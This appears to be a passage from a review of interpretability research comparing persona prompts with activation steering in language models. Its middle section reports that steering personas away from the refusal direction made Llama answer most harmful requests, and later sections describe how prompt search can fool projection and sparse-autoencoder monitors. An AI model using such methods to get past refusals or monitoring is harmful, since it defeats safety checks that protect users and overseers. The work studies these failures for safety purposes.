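| Male | −0.070 | −0.280 | −0.165 |
| White person | −0.040 | −0.110 | −0.130 |
| Black person | −0.105 | −0.100 | −0.130 |
| Psychotherapist | −0.080 | −0.035 | −0.120 |
| Engineer | −0.175 | −0.270 | −0.125 |
| Democratic supporter | +0.020 | −0.175 | −0.045 |
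| Republican supporter | −0.035 | −0.290 | −0.165 |

As expected, the empathetic persona raised the empathy score and the cynical persona lowered it, with cynicism having a much larger effect. In Qwen and Mistral, every other persona lowered the score, even the psychotherapist. In Llama, the 95% confidence interval was −0.18 to −0.03 for "black person" and −0.105 to 0.02 for "white person", so a change of less than about 0.07 could easily be noise.

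Prompting Llama to be empathetic made it express more emotion but lowered its scores by 0.25 on interpretations and 0.11 on explorations. The "black person" persona lowered Llama's score on emotional reactions by 0.105 and raised its score on interpretations by 0.48, but the gain didn't recur in Qwen or Mistral. Earlier work had examined group identity only through model outputs. *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2025) gave models a group identity and compared their predictions of how intensely other people felt emotions.

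The researchers then averaged the layer-15 activations over each reply and computed the cosine between that average and the emotional-reactions vector. Most personas barely changed the cosine. The largest change was 0.055, even though the score fell by as much as 0.74. This is more surprising than it would be for activations taken before the reply, because these include the model's own warm or cold words. The score and the cosine agreed best for the cynical persona.

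In Llama and Mistral, steering by adding or subtracting the vector moved the cosine and the score together, while personas could change the score a great deal with less movement of the cosine. Most of a persona's effect on emotional reactions therefore seems to come from changes that the cosine doesn't measure. Qwen's results are harder to interpret because even steering moved its cosine only weakly. Its activations may be so long compared with the vector that adding it barely changes their direction.

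For interpretations, Qwen's readings were tiny but followed the scores surprisingly well across the eight personas that don't concern politics:

| Persona | Change in interpretation score | Change in cosine with the interpretation vector |
|---|---|---|
| Psychotherapist | +0.200 | +0.005 |
| Empathetic person | +0.170 | +0.016 |
| Cynical person | +0.060 | +0.039 |
| Female | +0.010 | +0.002 |
| White person | −0.040 | −0.001 |
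| Male | −0.060 | −0.001 |
| Black person | −0.060 | −0.001 |
| Engineer | −0.090 | −0.005 |

The signs match in all eight rows, and the personas fall in nearly the same order in both columns, with a rank correlation of 0.88. The ordinary correlation is only 0.48, because the cynical persona moved the cosine almost eight times as far as the psychotherapist but gained less than a third as much in score. Several of the score changes are within the noise, so some of the agreement may be luck. Still, the size of these readings doesn't show that they carry no information.

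Adding a vector that raises a score doesn't necessarily close a gap between personas. When the researchers added the emotional-reactions vector in Llama, the score rose from 1.14 to 1.26 for "person" and from 1.03 to 1.08 for "black person". The gap went from 0.11 to 0.18, but the scores are noisy enough that it may not really have grown.

### How the captured share is computed

A persona might move the activations along a mixture of the three vectors that no single projection would reveal. To check, the researchers computed the captured share for all three together:

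1. For each persona and seeker, subtract the activation under "person" from the activation under the persona. This gives one shift per seeker.
2. Average the 200 shifts to get the persona's mean shift, d.
3. Replace the three vectors with three perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the same space.
4. Project d onto each direction, square the three results, add them up and divide by the squared length of d.

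If Q is the matrix whose columns are the three perpendicular directions, the last step is

captured share = |Qᵀd|² / |d|²

The vectors have to be made perpendicular because they overlap. If a shift lay exactly along the exploration vector, its share along that vector would be 100%, but it would also have a share of 0.43², or 18%, along the interpretation vector. The two shares would add up to 118%.

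The table shows the average over the ten personas, next to the share that a random three-dimensional subspace would capture if shifts were equally likely to point in any direction. That share is 3 divided by the number of dimensions, which is 4,096 in Llama and Mistral and 3,584 in Qwen.

| Model | Shifts for single seekers | Mean shifts | Random subspace | Mean share ÷ random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
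| Llama | 1.85% | 2.64% | 0.073% | 36 |
| Qwen | 2.63% | 3.08% | 0.084% | 37 |
| Mistral | 1.80% | 3.00% | 0.073% | 41 |

The share is higher for mean shifts, probably because averaging removes differences that come from individual conversations rather than the persona.

### How large 3% is

By this calculation, the vectors capture about 3% of the squared shift, roughly 40 times what a random subspace would capture by chance. This comparison makes the vectors look better than they are, because real activations vary far more along some directions than others. The researchers offer the random subspace only to give a sense of scale, not as a significance test.

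In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared a steering vector for sycophancy in Qwen3-14B with two sets of 320 random directions. For directions drawn from the whole space, the cosines with the vector had a standard deviation of 0.014, a typical share of 0.02%. For directions drawn from the eight dimensions where the activations varied most, the standard deviation was 0.338, a typical share of 11%. So two directions with no shared meaning can overlap hundreds of times more than random directions from the whole space would, because both lie among the dominant dimensions. The 3% for empathy could arise in the same way.

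A fairer control would shuffle the labels on the same human replies, build three vectors from them, and compute their captured share. If the shuffled vectors also captured about 3%, the result would have nothing to do with empathy. But this control can be too strict, because shuffled vectors can still resemble the real ones. When Luo and colleagues randomly swapped which side of each pair counted as positive, a quarter of the resulting vectors still had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the original. A study that uses this control should therefore report how closely the shuffled vectors resemble the real ones.

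The three empathy vectors capture about 2% of the variation in the shifts, around a tenth of what the best three directions could capture. That comparison is based on what was left after the researchers removed the part of the shifts along the three vectors. The top two directions in the remainder accounted for 17% to 20% of its variance and the top five for 27% to 30%, so the best three directions overall would capture roughly a fifth to a quarter of the total variation. The percentages for the remainder must describe shifts for single seekers, because ten persona averages can differ along at most nine directions, and the top five would then explain more than half.

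The average also covers ten very different personas, only two of which name an attitude toward people. There is little reason to expect "Democratic supporter" to move a model mainly along empathy. A share of 3% for the empathetic persona would be a much stronger result than 3% for the engineer, but the average does not show each persona's share.

### Why a small share can still predict behavior

The projection can predict behavior well even when the captured share is low. Suppose three prompts move the activations 1, 2 and 3 units along a trait vector, and 5.7, 11.4 and 17.1 units in perpendicular directions. The captured share is 3% each time. If the trait scores rise by 10, 20 and 30 points, the correlation between projection and score is 1. The perpendicular movement might affect the character's vocabulary or sentence length but not the trait.

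Conversely, if every prompt moved the activations the same distance straight along the vector, the share would be 100%, but we couldn't use the projection to tell which prompt produced more of the trait.

A signal can matter a lot inside a network even if it explains little of the variance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to sort inputs perfectly by two properties, one simple and one complicated. In the layer just before the output, the simple property explained over 50% of the variance and the complicated one about 5%, so someone who ranked signals by variance would have dismissed the complicated property.

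The 3% captured share suggests that adding the three empathy vectors can't reproduce a persona prompt's effect on the model. The weak movement of the projections is evidence about a separate question, whether the vectors can monitor a persona's empathy. That depends on how well the projections match the empathy scores, and the results are poor for emotional reactions and more encouraging, though uncertain, for interpretations in Qwen.

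Neither result shows whether the other 97% contains the cause of the empathy changes or only the rest of the character. To test this, a researcher could hold a model's activations along the three vectors at their values under "person" while the model writes as a cynic, and leave everything else alone. If the replies stayed cold, the coldness would have to come from outside the three vectors.

### Human replies or prompted ones

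Studies with prompted vectors have found closer agreement, most clearly in the regressions of projections on graded prompts. The use of human text may explain the difference. A model may represent "this reply on Reddit is kind" differently from "I am being kind", and a persona prompt would change only the second. Luo and colleagues cite evidence that changing only the source of the activations can change whether steering works.

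Human replies also differ in many ways besides empathy. One way to check how well a vector represents the differences between positive and negative examples is to compare it with the difference within each pair. However, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* notes that the result depends on how the examples are paired. Replies to different posts have no natural pairing, so it is harder to tell whether the average difference describes any of the individual differences well.

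Prompted vectors don't reliably do better, though. In *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, Cadile (2025) built empathy directions from 50 pairs of texts that Claude and GPT-4 wrote under instructions to put either human wellbeing or the task first. In Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, projections correlated at 0.71 with human ratings of 12 replies. With so few replies, the true correlation could be from about 0.2 to 0.9.

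Qwen2.5-7B's direction perfectly separated the empathetic texts from the others in 15 held-out pairs, but its scores for the 12 replies from Phi-3 had a correlation of −0.06 with the ratings. A direction can evidently separate extreme examples perfectly and still fail to rank ordinary ones. Cadile points out that different models store concepts along different directions, but that doesn't explain the failure if Qwen read the replies and used its own direction. It presumably did, because the two models' activation vectors have different numbers of dimensions, so Qwen's direction couldn't be applied to Phi-3's activations.

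*Data-Driven Empathy Persona Vector Extraction Technique*, by Jeong, Kim and colleagues, comes closest to a direct comparison. They had Llama-3-8B imitate empathetic replies from a collection of human conversations and built a vector from the imitations. A judge rated the model's empathy at 4.41 out of 5 without steering, 4.74 with a standard persona vector and 4.66 with the new vector, which reduced accuracy and fluency less than the standard one did. A vector built without human examples to imitate left the rating at 4.41. Human examples can thus yield a vector that works about as well as the standard kind, though the model still wrote the text used to build it. Jeong and colleagues tested steering, not whether prompts move activations along the vector.

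The choice of personas may explain at least as much as the choice of text. Graded prompts instruct the model to show the trait being measured, whereas "engineer" and "Republican supporter" don't mention empathy. The readings matched the scores best for "cynical person", which comes close to describing a lack of empathy. Prompted vectors may also have an unfair advantage on graded prompts, because the vectors partly reflect the instruction itself.

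Building three versions of each vector in the same model would separate these explanations. One would come from human replies, one from the model's replies to warm and cold instructions, and one from the model's uninstructed replies, sorted afterward by score. If only the instructed version captured much of the persona shifts, the instruction would be the likely reason. If both versions built from the model's replies did but the human version did not, the problem would be the human text. If all three captured about 3%, the personas would be changing something other than empathy.

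## The same personality given by prompt and by steering

Another way to test whether a persona prompt works through a trait vector is to give a model the same personality by prompt and by steering, and compare how it behaves. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Persona Non Grata* and counted how often the model gave unsafe answers to harmful requests. With a conscientious and agreeable persona, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers 3.8% of the time when the persona came from a system prompt and 81.8% of the time when it came from steering.

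### Twenty-five personalities, three methods

The personalities come from the Big Five, a standard model in psychology that describes people by five traits: openness to new ideas, conscientiousness (being organized and careful), extraversion, agreeableness (being warm and cooperative) and neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety and other negative emotions). Li and colleagues set each trait to high, moderate or low, which gave them 25 profiles:

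- ten with one trait high or low and the other four moderate
- ten that combine two or more high or low traits
- four based on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, which psychologists call the Dark Triad
- one neutral profile with every trait moderate

They induced the profiles in three ways. The first was a system prompt of about 50 words, mostly adjectives for the traits. The second added five harmless sample dialogues in which the persona speaks. The third was steering. For each trait, they took 200 pairs of sentences, one showing a high level of the trait and one a low level, and averaged the differences between their activations. They scaled this average to length 1 and added it at eight layers (8 to 15 of 32 in Llama). For a low trait they subtracted the vector, and for a profile with several traits they summed the vectors.

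Each model then received about 380 harmful requests in eight categories. The classifier Llama Guard 3 labeled each reply safe or unsafe. The table shows the average share of unsafe replies across all profiles except the neutral one, which has its own column.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Persona prompt | Persona prompt and dialogues | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3% | 17.3% | 5.9% | 61.8% |
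| Gemma-3-27B | 10.7% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8% | 25.2% | 22.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.3% | 28.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |

Llama was most vulnerable to steering, while Gemma and both Qwen models were most vulnerable to persona prompts. The danger rankings of prompted personas were similar across models, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.96 between pairs of models. A developer who tested only prompts would therefore find similar rankings across models but miss Llama's main weakness.

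Gemma's low rates of unsafe answers under steering are harder to interpret. Its average was almost the same as with a neutral prompt, and the rates for all 24 steered personas fell between 9.5% and 11.7%. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that Gemma's safety training is robust to steering, but the steering may have been too weak to have an effect. They used vectors of the same length in all four models, although activations can be much longer in one model than in another, and they checked only in Llama that steering made the replies express the intended personality. The same doubt applies to Qwen3.5-27B. Steering clearly did affect Qwen3.5-9B, where the competitive achiever profile gave unsafe answers 44.5% of the time when steered and 10.0% when prompted.

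### Matching the strength of the two methods

The most striking case in Llama is the conscientious and agreeable persona. When prompted, it was barely less safe than the neutral profile, but when steered, it had the highest rate of unsafe replies of all 24 personas, above even the profile that combines the whole Dark Triad. The difference appeared in all eight categories of request, with rates of 0% to 14% under prompting and 54% to 100% under steering. According to Li and colleagues, the steered replies were coherent and on topic, so the classifier wasn't just mislabeling garbled text.

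To test the objection that the steering was much stronger than the prompt, Li and colleagues gave Llama 50 everyday prompts and had another model, Qwen2.5-14B, rate the personality in each reply from −2 to 2 on every trait. They compared the prompted personas with steered ones at five coefficients from 0.25 to 1.5 and chose the coefficient at which the two sets of ratings were closest on average. This was 1.0, which they had already used in the main experiment, so the matched comparison gives the same 81.8%.

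Steering only approximately matched prompting for the conscientious and agreeable persona, which matters most here. Li and colleagues chose a single coefficient for three personas. At 1.0, the gap between steered and prompted ratings averaged 0.22 points, but it was 0.41 for this persona. They report the size of this gap but not its direction, so the steered version may have expressed its personality more strongly than the prompted one, or less strongly. A coefficient of 0.75 would have reduced the gap only to 0.33. A better match seems unlikely to bring 81.8% close to 3.8%, but giving each persona its own coefficient would have been a fairer test.

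The same check shows that the reversal isn't universal. A persona with low conscientiousness became safer under steering, going from 41.4% to 29.5%.

Li and colleagues also varied the steering strength for five personas. At a coefficient of 0.25, the personas gave unsafe answers 11.3% of the time on average, compared with 21.1% when prompted. At a coefficient of 2, the average was 70.2%. At every strength, the personas that were safer when prompted tended to be more dangerous when steered. This tendency was strongest at the two lowest coefficients, where the rank correlation was −0.9, so excessive steering can't explain the reversed order.

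The correlation of −0.9 is based on only five personas, however. Its reported p-value is 0.037, but an exact test gives 0.083. The reversal is very clear for a few personas but modest across all 24, where the rank correlation at the standard strength was −0.37.

The reversal also occurs in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which reasons in writing before it answers. This model gave unsafe answers 6.3% of the time when prompted to be conscientious and agreeable, and 60.0% of the time when steered toward the same persona with a coefficient of 4. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, showed no clear reversal.

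### Steering away from refusal

Li and colleagues' explanation involves the refusal direction, which researchers usually compute by subtracting the mean activation for harmless requests from the mean for harmful ones. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that adding refusal directions generally makes models refuse requests they would otherwise accept, with the largest effect in a Llama model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the conscientiousness vector points partly opposite to the refusal direction, so steering toward conscientiousness would also push the model away from refusing.

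The table compares the cosine similarity between each trait vector and the refusal direction, averaged over 17 layers, to the rates of unsafe answers for the single-trait personas.

| Trait | Cosine with refusal | Unsafe when steered high | Unsafe when steered low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.09 | 81.0% | 40.7% |
| Conscientiousness | −0.16 | 77.2% | 29.5% |
| Extraversion | −0.03 | 48.0% | 62.5% |
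| Agreeableness | −0.11 | 72.3% | 45.3% |
| Neuroticism | +0.08 | 8.7% | 62.5% |

The cosines are small, but steering acts at eight layers, so the pushes can add up. For the conscientious and agreeable persona, they total about 2.6 units away from refusal by layer 15, if the layers in between leave them unchanged. That total is substantial, since the distance between the means for harmful and harmless requests grows from 2.5 units at layer 8 to 7.7 at layer 24.

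As the refusal account predicts, the more a trait's vector points away from refusal, the more unsafe the high persona is compared with the low one, with a correlation of 0.97 across the five traits. A separate study, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026), found that overlap with the refusal direction also predicted steering's effect on safety in five of six other models.

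But the account doesn't explain why nearly all the steering made Llama less safe. Subtracting the conscientiousness vector pushes the model toward refusal, so it should have lowered the rate below the neutral profile's 3.3%, but the rate rose to 29.5%. The same happened with openness, extraversion and agreeableness, and even high neuroticism was above 3.3%. Steering at eight layers at once may disrupt Llama's refusals in general, and movement along the refusal direction may lessen or worsen that disruption. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how large this general effect is.

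The account also assumes that prompting the persona does not shift the model's activations away from the refusal direction. Projecting the prompted activations onto that direction would test this directly.

### How far apart the activations are

Li and colleagues did compare the activations under the two methods, but for other personas: low conscientiousness, high agreeableness and high neuroticism. Averaged over layers 8 to 24, the cosine between prompted and steered activations was 0.51 to 0.54. The cosine fell below 0.2 at some layers between 21 and 23, well after the last steered layer. Activations from the two kinds of prompt, with and without sample dialogues, had average cosines of 0.83 to 0.92 with each other. Li and colleagues conclude that prompting and steering work through different pathways.

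The contrast is probably overstated. These are cosines between whole activations, with no baseline subtracted, so any two prompts will look similar. The steering may also have been stronger than in the safety tests, because Li and colleagues used a coefficient of 4 for some of their comparisons of activations. The distances suggest that this comparison was one of them. A single trait vector with a coefficient of 1 adds at most 8 units over eight layers, but the steered activations ended up more than 40 units from the baseline, though later layers could have amplified the effect of a smaller coefficient.

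In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) made a more controlled comparison. They had a model write a reply under a trait prompt, ran the same reply through the model without that prompt, and took the difference in activations at each token. Because the text is identical, this difference is the effect of the prompt itself. It was strong on some tokens and almost absent on others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector to every token.

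They then measured how well steering reproduces that effect in Llama-3.2-3B, using sycophancy. At the layer where they added a single vector, steering moved the activations further from the prompted ones. In later layers, the steered activations were closer to the prompted ones than unsteered activations were, so the model seems to correct part of the mismatch. A projection taken at the steering layer could therefore match the prompt's even though steering has made the activation as a whole less like the prompted one.

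Heyman and Vandeputte trained a steering method to imitate a sycophancy prompt, using one direction per layer but a separate strength for each token. From layer 10 onward, steering matched the prompt's activations more closely than other prompts asking for sycophancy did. So a trait prompt may act largely along one direction at each layer, with a strength that varies by token.

That direction isn't necessarily the persona vector. Heyman and Vandeputte steered three models with standard difference-of-means vectors at one layer, keeping the text as coherent as under prompting. Average trait scores were 29 to 35 out of 100, compared with 72 to 96 for prompting and 84 to 96 for the trained method. The trained method differs from standard steering in its directions, layers and strengths, so this comparison doesn't show which of these matters most.

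Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under their assumptions, almost surely no prompt exactly reproduces a steered activation. Because text comes in discrete tokens, prompts produce a scattered set of points in activation space, and adding a vector to one of them will almost never land exactly on another. They also searched for prompts that matched activations steered with a persona vector for evil in three small models, and the search failed at the first token every time.

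The theorem concerns exact matches. Mishra and colleagues leave open whether a prompt could come close, and a close match would be good enough for most purposes. Two paraphrases of the same instruction also almost surely give different activations, even if the model behaves the same way under both. So the size and direction of the differences matter much more than whether there are any.

### Agreement on a single reading

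Li and colleagues matched their personas on a judge's rating of the text, but the same problem arises when personas are matched on projections. In the worked example in the first section, a prompt and a steering vector both gave a projection of 4.8, with activations of (4, 3) and (2.56, 4.08) respectively. If the model refused harmful requests whenever the first number was above 3, it would refuse when prompted and comply when steered, despite having the same projection.

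Prompting and steering can give similar results on one measure and very different results on another. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) made Llama-3.1-8B express emotions such as joy and anger, using either a plain instruction or a vector added at every layer. The model's free writing showed the intended emotion 74.6% of the time with the instruction and 72.7% with the vector. But when the model had to pick its current emotion from a list, it chose the intended one 100% of the time with the instruction and 1.7% with the vector.

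A different vector, added only at layers 16 and 17, didn't produce this mismatch. It scored 74.6% on free writing and 98.6% on the list, about the same as the instruction. Some steering setups may therefore match a prompt on several measures, but a researcher who checked only the free writing couldn't have told the two vectors apart.

Success with a trait doesn't carry over to a whole character either, seemingly because a character requires more than steering along one direction. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly higher than prompting it on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) but much lower on persona archetypes (67.1 against 88.7).

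A second projection can capture what the first misses, as with the angel and the demon. Measuring Li and colleagues' steered persona along the refusal direction might have revealed its danger before it answered any request.

### Different vectors with the same effect

The steering vector may also not be unique. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that infinitely many vectors can have the same effect on a model's output, so researchers can't tell from behavior alone which one represents the trait.

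Their proof treats the rest of the network as approximately linear. If steering adds αv to the activation h, the scores for the next token become

output(h + αv) ≈ output(h) + αJv

The matrix J gives the effect of a small change in each entry of h on each score. If a vector v₀ has no effect on the scores, then Jv₀ = 0 and J(v + v₀) = Jv. Steering with v + v₀ therefore has the same effect on the scores as steering with v.

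This matters more for reading than for steering. Suppose the output depends only on the first of two numbers, so the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) steer identically. If a prompt shifts the activation by (0, 3), the output doesn't change and neither does the projection onto (1, 0), but the projection onto (1, 1) rises by 3/√2, or about 2.1. Reading with (1, 1) would therefore give a false alarm, even though both vectors pass the steering test.

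The proof requires v₀ to have no effect on any prompt's output, because J depends on the prompt. It also requires that such a vector exists. It might not, because a model has far more possible tokens than entries in an activation, so a change in any direction could in principle affect the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that most directions have almost no effect in practice, based on how activations varied over 200 prompts. But 200 activations can vary along at most 199 directions, so this method would show no variation in most of a space with thousands of dimensions, whatever the model. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't verified that the directions in which activations don't vary are the ones with no effect on the output. The result also holds only for steering weak enough for the linear approximation to work.

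The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B and covered five traits, including formality and agreeableness. Random perpendicular vectors of length 1 were added to each steering vector, and classifiers scored the trait in the output. The scores hardly changed, differing by about 0.12 standard deviations on average in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. However, the steering vectors weren't scaled to length 1, so the random additions may have been small relative to them.

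A second test added perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vector and measured the change in next-token scores. The additions changed the scores by 54% to 105% as much as the steering had, so the steered outputs were far from identical. Venkatesh and Kurapath still count this as support, because replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length changed the scores more. But a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the steering vector, so the replacement moves the activation about √2 times as far as the addition does. If all directions mattered equally, the change from adding would be about 0.71 times the change from replacing. In Qwen the ratio was between 0.67 and 0.73. In Llama it was lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, which is some evidence that the additions had less effect than expected from distance alone.

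So the experiments support a weaker claim than the theorem. Many vectors can give nearly the same score for one trait, even when they change the rest of the output considerably. This is enough to undermine the usual inference from steering, because a vector that makes a model agreeable may be one of many that do, and the others could give quite different projections for the same prompt.

### From steering to prompts

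Steering shows that moving the activations along a direction is sufficient to produce a behavior. A prompt could produce the same behavior by changing the activations in some other way, so even if only one steering vector produced the behavior, that wouldn't show how the prompt does it.

The prompts that researchers use to extract a persona vector move the average activation along that vector by construction. This doesn't establish that the movement causes the behavior, or that differently worded prompts cause the same movement. As with the empathy personas, testing whether the movement causes the behavior would require holding the projection onto the vector fixed while the prompt is in place.

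*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) steered a model along Big Five directions while it chose between extraverted and introverted statements. The paper reports that steering shifted the choices smoothly from one extreme to the other when the prompt contained no character. When the system prompt described a character, the model's answers matched the description at every steering strength tested. If the prompt and the vector simply pushed in opposite directions along one line, strong enough steering should have canceled the prompt. The description may have acted through another route, or its effect may have been too large for the tested strengths to cancel. Forced choices are easy to answer from the description alone, so steering could still have changed how the model wrote.

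## Prompts found by searching for a change in projection

In *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) changed a model's activations with prompts instead of steering them directly. They used a program to search for short prompts that push the activations away from an unwanted trait, then checked whether the trait became rarer in the model's answers. Sycophantic answers fell from 72% to 50% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 86% to 50% in Qwen2.5-7B. However, each question had two possible answers, so guessing would also give 50%.

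### From a direction to a prompt

The researchers built the trait's direction in two ways. One method, RESGA, uses the ordinary difference of means. The other, SAEGA, splits the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder and combines the directions of 20 features linked to the trait:

v = Σ wᵢ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

Here wᵢ is the direction that the autoencoder uses to detect feature i, and aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the feature's average activity on examples with and without the trait. The paper is inconsistent about how the features were chosen. According to one passage, the researchers chose features that changed the model's behavior when altered. According to another, they chose features whose activity differed most between the two sets of examples.

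The search then looks for a prompt t with the highest possible score:

score(t) = −(e(t) · v) / |e(t)| − λ × (average surprise of the tokens in t)

The activation e(t) is measured after the model has read the prompt and a question, but before it answers. The first term is the cosine with v, multiplied by −|v|, so it rises as the activation points less in the trait's direction. The second term penalizes unnatural text, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned it given the preceding tokens.

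Text has no small steps, so the program can't slide smoothly toward a better prompt. It uses an algorithm from Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, which works by trial and replacement:

1. Start with 100 random prompts of eight tokens, each with its own value of λ.
2. Use the gradient of the score to estimate which replacement tokens would help most at each position.
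3. Make variants of each prompt by swapping one token for a promising alternative.
4. Run the variants through the model and keep the best one for each λ.
5. Repeat 1,000 times, occasionally keeping one prompt and starting the others afresh.

The search produces a range of prompts, from fairly natural ones that shift the activations a little to garbled ones that shift them a lot. Saini and colleagues tested these on validation questions and chose among them based on how the model behaved.

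Most of the printed examples are fragments of several languages and bits of code. One of the more readable examples, for sycophancy in Llama, mentions a Confederate telegraph and its editor and publisher, and has no visible connection with flattery. The program attaches each prompt to a question, so the results are only indirect evidence about system prompts.

### What happened to the answers

The researchers tested sycophancy, hallucination and a preference for short-term rewards in Llama, Qwen and Gemma 3 4B. Each model's answer was the option it gave the higher probability. The table shows the percentage of answers that were the unwanted option. The last two columns are averages over the three models.

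| Method | Sycophancy, Llama | Sycophancy, Qwen | Sycophancy, Gemma | Hallucination | Short-term reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added prompt | 72.5 | 86.0 | 82.0 | 51.5 | 55.7 |
| Handwritten prompt, such as "Answer honestly" | 70.5 | 72.0 | 80.0 | 46.9 | 45.3 |
| Steering with the difference of means | 54.5 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 48.3 | 48.8 |
| Token search guided by the answers | 55.8 | 73.5 | 58.7 | 48.8 | 49.3 |
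| Prompts rewritten by GPT-4o | 54.8 | 56.1 | 71.5 | 44.5 | 37.0 |
| RESGA | 49.9 | 50.6 | 62.7 | 45.9 | 37.2 |
| SAEGA | 49.8 | 50.0 | 70.7 | 45.6 | 36.8 |
| RESGA with a random direction | 74.1 | 84.6 | 81.5 | 69.1 | 53.3 |

The paper's headline result, a fall in sycophancy from 79.24% to 49.90%, is SAEGA's average for Llama and Qwen. With Gemma included, the average falls from 80.2% to 56.8%. GPT-4o, which rewrote prompts without access to activations, did about as well as either method on the other two traits.

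The last row is the best evidence that the trait direction matters. When the program searched along a random direction instead, sycophancy stayed within about two points of its original rate in all three models. But activations vary little along most random directions, so the search may have been unable to move them far. A direction for an unrelated trait, such as formality, would have been a fairer control.

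In the same row, prompts from the random-direction search raised Gemma's hallucination score from 58% to 85%, a bigger change than either real direction produced for that trait, so odd text can easily change this score. The improvements on hallucination are also small. The standard error for one model is about four points if the test had roughly 164 questions, as most of the searched prompts' percentages imply. The handwritten-prompt and steering percentages fit a test of 138 questions instead, so the rows may not describe the same test.

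Saini and colleagues plot the projections but do not give before-and-after averages. Without an added prompt, projections on the sycophancy direction varied widely between questions. RESGA moved the average toward zero but left a wide spread, while SAEGA's projections clustered tightly near zero. The two methods produced almost the same rate of sycophancy in Llama and Qwen, even though their projections were distributed very differently.

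SAEGA's prompts also often moved the activations perpendicular to the steering direction. As with the empathy personas, a prompt can apparently change a trait without moving the activations mainly along the difference of means. The prompts put the model in a less unusual state than steering did. The autoencoder normally found about 50 active features per token, compared with 50 to 60 under SAEGA's prompts and more than 150 under steering.

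### Why selecting by projection is a stricter test

In the graded-prompt studies, a person or a language model wrote each prompt to express a trait, and the wording could raise both the projection and the trait. In this search, mentioning honesty or flattery does not in itself raise a prompt's score. If the resulting prompt still changes how much the model flatters, the direction has helped find a cause of flattery that nobody deliberately wrote into the prompt.

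A search is also more likely than a correlation to expose rare failures. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 prompts have projections that match their trait scores exactly, with both measured in standard deviations from the mean. The other ten are odd strings with average trait scores but projections five standard deviations below the mean. The correlation across all 1,000 would still be 0.89, but a search for the ten lowest projections would return only the odd strings.

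This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that selecting harder on the measure keeps helping if extreme errors in it are rarer than extreme values of the real goal, but can become useless or even harmful if those errors are more common.

The study weakens its test by using behavior to choose the final prompts, since a few of 100 candidates might reduce sycophancy by luck. Luck alone probably doesn't explain the result, because the random-direction searches presumably used the same final selection and found nothing for sycophancy. But the results don't show that the prompt with the lowest projection was also the least sycophantic. Plotting projection against behavior for all the candidates would show whether it was. Like any comparison between prompts, though, the plot wouldn't show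 whether projection predicts which questions get flattering answers under a single prompt.

The search also started from handwritten instructions. "It is important to correct misconceptions respectfully" gave an error rate of 71.2%, apparently for sycophancy in Llama. The search turned it into "question. It is essential to correct misconceptions", which gave 51.7%. A person grading the two by their wording would score them similarly. The projection may reflect a real difference that a reader would miss, or the stray first word may have disrupted the model's choice between the answers.

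### How the search can exploit the measure

Part of the risk is that the score uses a cosine, which can fall even when the projection doesn't. In the worked example from the first section, where v = (3, 4), the activation (1, 2) has a projection of 2.2 and a cosine of 0.98. Moving it perpendicular to v, to (−3, 5), leaves the projection at 2.2 but lowers the cosine to 0.38, which the search would count as a large improvement. Perpendicular movement alone can make the cosine approach zero but never reach it, so a negative cosine would require movement along v.

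Searches for prompts that make a particular word more likely can also find shortcuts. Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that made a model likely to say a chosen word, and they had to ban that word from the prompts because the search often just repeated it. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tried to make "rash" a more likely description of a politician's healthcare plan. Their algorithm produced a nonsensical sentence about shingles, fever and headache, which made the medical sense of the word more likely.

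Readings based on sparse autoencoders may be especially easy to fool. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which changing one token could replace most of the strongest features, while a simple classifier still detected the text's original topic or sentiment about as often as before.

Saini and colleagues found a shortcut in their own results. The sycophantic answer was often labeled (A), and some prompts, particularly RESGA's, contained the letter "b". Language models tend to repeat text from their prompts, so the letter can make answer (B) more likely without making the model less sycophantic. Some of the printed prompts for short-term reward also contain a capital B, including SAEGA's example for Llama, where the rate fell from 54% to 31.5%.

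The letter could have entered through the final selection, which rewarded any prompt that improved the answers. The direction v could also explain it. If the sycophantic examples used to build v mostly ended in "(A)", v would partly represent the letter A, and a "b" in the prompt would lower the projection.

Asking every question twice, with the answer labels swapped, would separate these shortcuts from real changes. A model that always picks B would choose the sycophantic answer in exactly one of the two versions and score 50%, which Saini and colleagues call perfect neutralization. A model that answers based on the content would choose the same answer under either label.

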